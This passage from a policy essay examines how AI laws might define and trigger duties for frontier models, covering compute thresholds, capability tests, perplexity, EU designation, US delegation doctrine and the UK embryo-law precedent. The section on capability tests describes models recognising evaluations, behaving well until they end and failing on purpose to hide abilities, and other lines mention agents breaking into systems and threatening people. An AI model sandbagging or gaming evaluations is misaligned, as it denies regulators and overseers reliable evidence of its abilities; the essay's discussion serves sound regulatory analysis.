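A tenfold speedup on half of the work makes the whole 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast, while the same speedup on 90 percent of the work makes it 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3, times as fast. Two laboratories could therefore report the same result on the same tasks and be on opposite sides of a legal threshold set at doubling. To determine which side a laboratory is on, a regulator would need records of how its researchers spend their time, including how long they wait for computers to finish experiments.

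### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three other federal proposals rely less on describing a future capability in the statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

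With these powers, an official can examine an actual model instead of interpreting a phrase written years earlier. That makes it easier to leave harmless existing systems alone. It also changes the dispute from whether a model is dangerous to whether the official had enough evidence to think so, a kind of question US courts often review. But the official still needs some standard for what counts as "dangerous", because an agency that blocks one model and allows another with similar test results will have to explain the difference.

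The two Acts would give developers notice at different times. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer would know beforehand whether it could release its model, provided it could tell that the model was "advanced". It could still spend heavily on training and then learn that it may not sell the result. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which may make it harder for developers to predict whether the government will block a model.

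The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This needs no definition of a capability, because an event triggers the liability. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the victim could show that the agents broke in and that OpenAI had not meant them to. "Unintended" is harder to apply when a customer tells an agent to collect a debt by any means and the agent threatens someone. The developer did not intend the threat, but the customer may have, so a drafter should say whose intention matters.

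The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials could not set such a limit without a measure of growth, which both the draft and Amodei's November proposal lack.

### What "much stronger" would mean in law

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they let a much stronger model help build the next one. This is clear enough as a policy, but a legal duty would also have to specify how to measure a model's strength, which model to compare it with, and how large a difference counts as "much stronger".

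METR's time horizon could serve as the measure. It has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, which shows how much depends on the size of the jump. A hypothetical example is a developer whose horizon grows at that rate but who makes no progress during a 90-day wait.

| Jump that triggers a wait | Months of progress before each wait | Resulting doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 3.6 | 6.6 months |
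| 4-fold | 7.2 | 5.1 months |
| 10-fold | 12.0 | 4.5 months |

A wait triggered by a two-fold jump nearly halves the pace of progress, while one triggered by a ten-fold jump slows progress by about a fifth. The true effect would be smaller, because a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. Two legislators who both support "a wait before a much stronger model" might be voting for quite different policies, depending on the size of jump they have in mind.

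The measure is also too imprecise to confirm most of these jumps. METR's confidence interval for one model in early 2026 spanned a twelve-fold range. A developer told to wait because its model was four times stronger could reasonably reply that nobody had demonstrated an increase of that size.

The choice of comparison matters too. At METR's rate, a model still in training improves by about 4.5 percent a week, so a developer that compares each week's version with the previous week's will never find a much stronger one. The law would have to require comparison with the last model that completed a wait. It would also have to specify whether developers compare new models with their own or with the best in the industry. If they used their own as the baseline, a company far behind would have to wait after catching up, even though its rivals already used something better. If they used the industry's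 best, only the leader would ever wait, and it would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models.

"Help build" is easier to define. A list of prohibited uses, such as writing training code, designing experiments and producing training data, would let an engineer know in advance what was off limits. Companies already keep records of much of this work, which inspectors could check.

### The embryo that needed no fertilization

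A definition can pass all three tests and still fail later. The British Parliament wrote such a definition into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which required a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body. Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", which it said happens when a two-cell zygote appears. A clinic could tell in advance what the Act covered, the definition covered nothing unintended, and a scientist with a microscope could settle a dispute.

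In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilized egg with one from an adult sheep's cell. The egg began to divide as an embryo does, but no sperm had fertilized it. If someone did the same with human cells, the result would not meet the Act's definition, so the Act, read literally, would not require a licence to create it or place it in a woman's womb.

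The UK Parliament foresaw the danger of cloning when it passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, the method its drafters expected. Dolly the sheep was later cloned by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which the ban did not cover.

Bruno Quintavalle of the ProLife Alliance, which opposed research on embryos, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. The government argued that it did. On November 15, 2001, the judge agreed with Quintavalle, which left nothing in the Act to stop anyone from trying to clone a person in Britain. Ministers rushed a bill through Parliament, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law 19 days later, on December 4. The new law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by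 fertilization. It did not regulate the creation of cloned embryos for research.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously upheld that decision in March 2003. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to distinguish between fertilized and unfertilized embryos when it knew of only one kind. He read the words about fertilization as fixing the moment from which the Act protects an embryo. The Act's purpose was to control live human embryos created outside the body, however people made them, and a cloned embryo was very similar to one made by fertilization. But the judges did not extend the Act's specific ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus to cloning. Cloning for research therefore needed a licence but was not forbidden, and in 2004 the regulator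 licensed a team in Newcastle to do it.

Bringing human cloning under regulation depended on several conditions. Judges could see from the text of the 1990 Act that it was meant to regulate every embryo outside the body through licensing. Cloned embryos closely resembled the embryos the Act already covered. A regulator already existed and could take on the extra work. Nobody had yet cloned a human being, so there was time to act, and Parliament could close the most urgent gap within weeks.

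Suppose a law covers any "system" with a certain ability, and a thousand agents together have the ability though none has it alone. A judge would have to decide whether the group is one system. The law's purpose might help, but only if the legislature wrote it down. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the legislation's aim as stopping companies "from building machines humans cannot control". A purpose clause along those lines would help a court more than a comparison with human performance does, and it would carry more weight in the statute than in a press release.

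American judges are also less willing to extend a criminal law to something new. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court refused to apply a law on stolen motor vehicles to a stolen airplane, although the law covered "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Holmes wrote that people deserve fair warning, in ordinary language, of what the law will punish. Congress did not add aircraft until 1945. Courts would probably be as cautious with a bill that carries 20-year prison sentences, so its drafters should not expect a court to fill a gap.

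In 2008 Parliament rewrote its definition of "embryo", removing the condition about fertilization and giving ministers the power to extend the definition by regulation as science develops. Biologists have since used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early human embryos, and published the first in 2021. It is unclear whether these meet the new definition, "a live human embryo", but a minister can now decide that without a new Act.

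## Choosing what triggers the duty: compute, tested capability, company size or designation

The UK's embryo law had a simple trigger because the duty applied whenever there was an embryo outside the body, which was the thing Parliament had defined. Legislators can seldom do the same for AI. They may worry about models that help people build weapons, but they can't see that ability by looking at a model, so they usually attach the duty to something easier to observe, such as the amount of computing used to train the model or the developer's revenue.

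Bommasani and colleagues advise drafters to start from the purpose of the law, then check when anyone can first measure the proposed trigger, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The timing limits what the duty can require, because a rule about choosing training data is of little use to a developer who learns only after releasing the model that the rule applies. Outside verification matters because a company that decides for itself whether a law covers it may decide that it doesn't. Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, researchers checked 391 employers and found published bias audits at only 18.

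### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the most common trigger in AI law, largely because developers can calculate it before they start. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

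Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a figure that negotiators chose in 2023 to cover the leading models of the time. Llama 3.1 405B passed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta could have calculated this before training began.

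The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is divided into many specialized parts and uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token. Only those active parameters count in the formula:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the model is over the threshold, so a law that uses compute has to specify how to count it.

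In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks and came close to the best closed models of the time. The compute trigger therefore put the weaker model in the upper tier and left out the stronger one. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a Commission spokesperson acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models were probably above the threshold. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, so some of its advantage was ordinary progress in training methods, which also makes a fixed threshold go out of date.

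An outsider can check a developer's compute figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Cloud companies already keep the billing records an inspector would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and US rules relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Billing records also don't cover chips that a developer owns, or training that it splits among several providers. Chips that count their own operations would close this gap, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install enough of them.

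### How ability can grow without more training compute

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that legislators were relying on larger training runs as the path to more capable AI just as companies were turning to other methods. One of these is inference-time computing, which means letting a finished model do more work on each request. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a piece of software in 5 percent of attempts. If it makes 60 independent attempts and tests each one, its chance of at least one success is

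1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

Using more computing at inference can make a model more capable without changing its training compute. This works best when a computer can easily check the answers, so it matters more for hacking than for growing a pathogen, where each check is a laboratory experiment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it uses enough computing at inference. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but none of the compute thresholds the paper surveys imposes any duty on inference.

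Developers can also avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". A student with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, this would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student would still be far below the threshold. The recital doesn't mention the much larger amount of computing used to train the teacher. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

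Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to modified models. A company can download an open model and train it further with a small fraction of the original compute. If only the new training counts, the company may build a highly capable model and stay far below the threshold. If the original training also counts, a hobbyist who makes a trivial change to Llama 3.1 405B inherits its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the duties of a frontier developer. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a middle course, under which someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

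A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies over time. Ansari reports in the paper on hardware that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that uses a tenth as much compute as the leaders will reach the leaders' current level in about 20 months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that the upper tier would cover only about 5 to 15 providers and doubted that the 10^25 threshold would continue to fit.

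Some dangerous models may need very little compute. Models that design proteins or read DNA are much smaller than leading language models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave models trained mainly on biological sequences a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one. Drafters can set separate thresholds like this only for kinds of model already known to need them.

### Making the duty depend on a test

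Under a capability trigger, the law names an ability, a regulator approves the test tasks and a threshold score, and the developer of any model that reaches the score has extra duties, such as tighter security or a delay before release. US law treats lead in children's products in a similar way. A laboratory measures the lead in the accessible parts, and the product is illegal if any part exceeds 100 parts per million. If the capability test is good, the duties that apply to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B will depend on what each model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

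Even on a good test, a model's score depends partly on chance. Suppose the duty applies to any model that completes at least 15 of 30 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. It will score below 15 about 23 percent of the time. If the developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the duty rises to about 54 percent. The rule therefore has to set the number of runs and how to combine their scores. It also has to specify which tools the model may use and how much the evaluator spends on each task, because a developer that benefits from a low score has little reason to help its model perform as well as it can.

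The trigger should be below the capability level that worries the legislature, because models improve between tests. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so a developer that tests every six months could see a roughly three-fold increase from one test to the next. If a legislature wanted safeguards in place before models reached a 30-hour horizon, it would have to set the trigger at about 10 hours. Lawmakers can't calculate a similar margin for biological weapons capability, because nobody has a comparable growth rate for it.

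Developers run many of these tests themselves, and very few outsiders can do the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialist organizations and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The nonprofit Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Developers usually took part in outside evaluations voluntarily and set the terms by contract, so an evaluator who published an embarrassing result risked losing access to the next model. A law can require access, but it also has to settle who pays. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for the business of the companies they assess may approve them without real scrutiny. They suggest that insurers or a fund administered by a regulator could pay instead, but they don't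 recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best.

Models can often recognize tests, which matters more once a score has legal consequences. Tests of how a model tends to behave are the most vulnerable, because a model that recognizes a test can easily behave well until it ends. To hide an ability, a model has to fail on purpose, and evaluators can make this harder by training it further on similar tasks, which may bring out abilities it did not show at first. This training requires deeper access than an ordinary customer has, and the law should make developers give evaluators that access. Even with this training, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whereas a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators did not draw it out, or that the model concealed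 it.

Developers can run partial tests during training, but they can't know what a model can do until it is finished. A capability trigger therefore suits duties about release, security and monitoring better than duties about how to train. Test results can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. A rule needs to specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise, developers will either have to repeat an expensive evaluation after every minor update or never have to repeat it.

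### Company size, and regulating developers

California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish information about the model upon release and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the framework requirement by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

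The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version uses California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can do one calculation for both states. The EU's compute threshold is lower. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above it but below the states' compute threshold, even though Meta's annual revenue is far more than $500 million.

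The argument for regulating developers instead of models is that much of the danger depends on how a company works. It may store a model's parameters insecurely, use an unreleased model carelessly in its own research or overrule its safety staff. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization. They also point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Regulating companies also avoids disputes about whether an updated model is a new one. A revenue test is easy to apply because large companies already keep audited accounts, and it spares start-ups that could not afford to comply.

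Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against triggers that depend only on a company's size. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, while a size test may cover a large company in another industry that is only trying out AI. California's SB 53 largely avoids covering such large companies, because a bank with $500 million in revenue is covered only if it trains a model above the compute threshold. But the law can still miss small companies with influential models. DeepSeek would have had no duties for V3 at any level of revenue, because the model used about 3 percent of the threshold amount of compute.

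A revenue threshold can also miss a company that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without selling a product. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require some disclosure but no safety framework. The threshold also applies with a delay, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A trigger based on AI research spending would cover such companies sooner, though regulators would have to decide which costs count.

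Bank regulators have had similar trouble with size thresholds. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision of US banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023, which put it below the threshold meant to identify banks whose failure would be dangerous. The authorities still invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect its depositors. Accountants could measure the bank's size exactly, but size was an imperfect guide to how much damage its failure would do.

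### Classification and designation under the AI Act

The EU combines a capability test, a compute threshold and individual decisions by officials. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. A model below that threshold can still qualify by either route.

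Annex XIII, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists seven criteria that the Commission has to consider when deciding whether to designate an individual model. They are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark and evaluation results, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

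DeepSeek-V3 would score high on some of these criteria and low on others. It has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, nearly as much training data and better test results, but it used far less compute and handles only text. The annex doesn't assign weights to the factors, so DeepSeek could not have predicted the outcome. It also could not easily have counted its users, because anyone can download an open model and run it without registering.

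A provider has to tell the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. For a developer that has planned a large training run, the two weeks may start before training begins. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue that "exceptionally" the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model is still classified as one with systemic risk.

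Suppose Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for the first time in December 2026. Its compute would still create the presumption, but the legal definition depends on a comparison with the leading models, and this one would be far behind them. Meta could reasonably argue that it doesn't have high-impact capabilities. Article 52 covers a slightly different case, in which a model meets the condition but is exceptionally safe, for example because it can only forecast the weather (though such a model might not count as general-purpose). A drafter who copies this system should explicitly let providers make both arguments. It would also help to set a deadline for the regulator's answer, which Article 52 does not do.

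If the Commission designates a model individually, the model's provider can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission also has to publish a list of the models in the class, so customers can see which models carry the extra duties.

Designation is the hardest trigger to evade, because officials can consider any relevant evidence and a developer has no fixed number to stay below. It is also the hardest to predict, and it works only if officials use it. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models. Designation may also come too late. If a developer has already published a model's parameters, officials can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies.

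### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity depends on what a model learned rather than on how much computing it took.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gave the two correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. The model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

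OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea of limits eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, but neither essay names an outside body to check the measurements.

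Perplexity is more closely connected than compute to what a model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a better model from the same number of operations, and that improvement shows in the model's perplexity score but not in its compute total. Developers can also forecast the score before training, so a perplexity threshold gives them nearly as much notice as a compute threshold.

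Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as programming. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, gives examples from Kaplan's data, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic calculates.

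| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that stopped any model with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

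Kaplan also argued that developers can change the score by adjusting the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The last objection is the most serious for a legislature, because a badly chosen trigger could change how companies build AI as well as fail to cover some of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would still allow. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-model frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If this holds for leading closed models, which Ivanov is not sure it does, a limit on perplexity could at best halve the pace of progress.

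In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. But the scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3. Caputo's warning was therefore right for 2025, but a law that ignored pretraining altogether would have missed the improvement in 2026.

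The scores are also hard to compare. Each developer tests on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the numbers. The average loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 250, one that divides it into 250 tokens averages 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 225 averages 1.11. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. A regulator could also keep a secret text and test every model on it. Neither step would measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

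Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what legislators worry about, but regulators would need reliable tests for each, and the speedup in AI research is especially hard to measure.

### A cheap filter before an expensive test

| Trigger | Can a developer predict it? | Does it track danger? | How could a developer avoid it? |
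|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Weakly, and a fixed figure becomes less accurate | Distillation, reuse, more computing at inference |
| Tested capability | Only roughly before the model is finished | Well, if a reliable test exists | Half-hearted testing; the model may also hide abilities |
| Company revenue | Yes, before each year begins | Weakly | Delay sales and rely on investors |
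| Designation | Hardly | As well as the officials' evidence allows | With difficulty, if officials act in time |
| Perplexity | Fairly well, by forecasting | Only for pretraining | More reinforcement learning, changes to the test format |

Most triggers that developers can predict are poor guides to danger, and it is expensive or uncertain to use the ones that track danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as a first filter that cheaply picks out models for closer examination. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also considers compute thresholds useful for screening but insufficient by themselves.

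An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to filter models by compute before testing their capabilities. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a capability test costs €2 million per model and identifies 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Testing every model costs €2 billion and finds nine dangerous models on average. If a strict compute filter selects 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing those costs €100 million and finds about seven. If a looser filter selects 150 models, including all ten dangerous ones, testing those costs €300 million and finds nine on average.

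The looser filter is affordable only if the models it selects face a test rather than the full set of safety duties. If those duties cost €20 million per model, imposing them on all 150 would cost €3 billion. The EU's system has this weakness because it imposes all the upper-tier duties on models above the compute threshold unless the provider successfully argues for an exemption. A drafter could instead require developers above a low threshold to notify the regulator and test their models, and impose the more expensive duties only where the results justify them.

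No single filter will catch every dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that any one of several thresholds could trigger an audit, with one for general ability and others for specific risks. A drafter could add separate filters for models trained on biological data and for those distilled from a model the law already covers. Designation could then cover a model such as DeepSeek-V3 that falls below all of them. Brundage and colleagues also mention letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions, which would help companies that a broad filter covers unnecessarily.

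The main objection to this two-stage design is that there may be no reliable test for an ability nobody has characterized. The law therefore needs to specify how to treat a model above the compute filter when no such test exists. Applying the safety duties until a test shows they are unnecessary gives developers a reason to help invent one, but they may pay for years to guard against a danger that isn't there. If the duties apply only once a test exists, developers benefit from not having one, and the public bears the risk. A drafter could divide the burden by setting two compute thresholds and applying the duties by default only above the higher one.

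## Leaving the technical detail to standards, codes and delegated acts

Laws that rely on compute thresholds, or on tests that researchers have not yet invented, need someone to revise the thresholds and approve the tests. Legislatures rarely have the time or the specialists for this, so they give the work to an executive body, a standards organization or a group of outside experts. Constitutions limit how much legislatures can delegate. In the EU, much of this work has been late, and the Commission has not yet updated the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

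### What the EU's legislature has to decide itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law give the Commission the power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power and settle the essential elements itself.

The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the EU's Court of Justice has had to. In 2010 the Council used a power in EU border law to issue rules letting guards on sea patrols stop and search ships and take the people on board to another country. Parliament sued, and in *Parliament v Council* (2012) the Court annulled the rules. It held that the legislature itself has to make political choices that weigh conflicting interests, and that the guards' powers could interfere seriously with people's fundamental rights.

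Under this test, Parliament and the Council have to decide whether developers of powerful models have safety duties, and what kind. The Commission could not use a delegated act to require a license for every large training run. It can raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the AI Act explicitly lets it change that figure. Lowering it to 10^20 would be open to challenge, because that would put many ordinary models in a class the Act reserves for the most advanced.

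Article 97 of the Act gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from August 1, 2024, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. When the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act. But they can't use this veto against inaction, such as the Commission leaving an outdated figure in place.

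### Limits in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate decisions as long as the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has found that principle missing in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine justices applied the same test and upheld a telephone subsidy program whose budget depends on an agency's decisions. A law directing the Commerce Department to set a compute threshold to identify models able to cause mass casualties would probably meet this test.

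Drafters have more reason to worry about how judges will read the delegation. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether the law let a fisheries agency make herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion by expressly asking it to define a term, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

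Suppose a federal law covers "dangerous frontier models" without specifying who defines them, and an agency applies it to a small model trained on DNA. The developer can ask a judge to decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a small model can be a frontier model. If the law instead covers models that meet criteria "the Secretary shall set by regulation" after considering compute, test results and training data, the dispute is mostly about whether the Secretary considered those factors properly. Any power to block training runs should also be explicit, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance.

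Congress cannot copy the EU's veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber acting alone may not cancel an executive decision. Both chambers have to pass a resolution to cancel an agency's rule, and the president, who usually supports the agency, can veto the resolution. An American drafter therefore has to put more of the control into the delegation itself.

### South Korea's blank for the compute figure

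South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems were trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The National Assembly chose compute as the measure and described the duties, but left the figure to a presidential decree. The government set it at 10^26 FLOP and added further conditions. Officials acknowledged that no model in the world met all the criteria when the act took effect.

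| | Where the figure is | Who can change it | What the legislature can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In the Act (10^25) | The Commission, by delegated act | Either institution can veto a change |
| South Korea | In a decree (10^26) | The president and cabinet | Amend the act |
| California's SB 53 | In the statute (10^26) | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 | Decide for itself |

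The Korean method is the quickest to update, and it let the National Assembly pass a law without arguing over a number that nobody could justify. But the Assembly's members voted without knowing whether the safety duties would cover twenty developers or none. The EU's method gives companies a number from the start and still allows updates without a new law. It has worked less well in practice because updates depend on the Commission deciding to use its power.

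### How harmonised standards fell behind

The AI Act leaves most of the detail for high-risk systems to harmonised standards. The Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. If they accept, committees of experts, many of them paid by their employers, write a draft. The national bodies then collect comments and vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority can still act against that company, but must first overcome the presumption.

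The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organizations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The committees were still developing the others.

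The delay arose partly because the Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees began work on requirements that negotiators were still changing. When the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, only nine months remained before the first deadline.

The subject was also unusual for a standards committee because it raised partly political questions. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether a toy has a sharp edge, but for a hiring tool they have to decide how much bias is acceptable, and against which groups. The committee could not simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly help an organization manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Every draft also needed broad agreement among national bodies, and each round of comments takes months. In October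 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on ways to save time, including skipping the final formal vote on drafts already approved at the comment stage.

The first standard was about quality management, probably because a committee can describe how a company should organize and document its work without settling how to measure whether a model is accurate or robust. If researchers don't yet have a reliable test, a standards committee that is delegated the question won't have one either.

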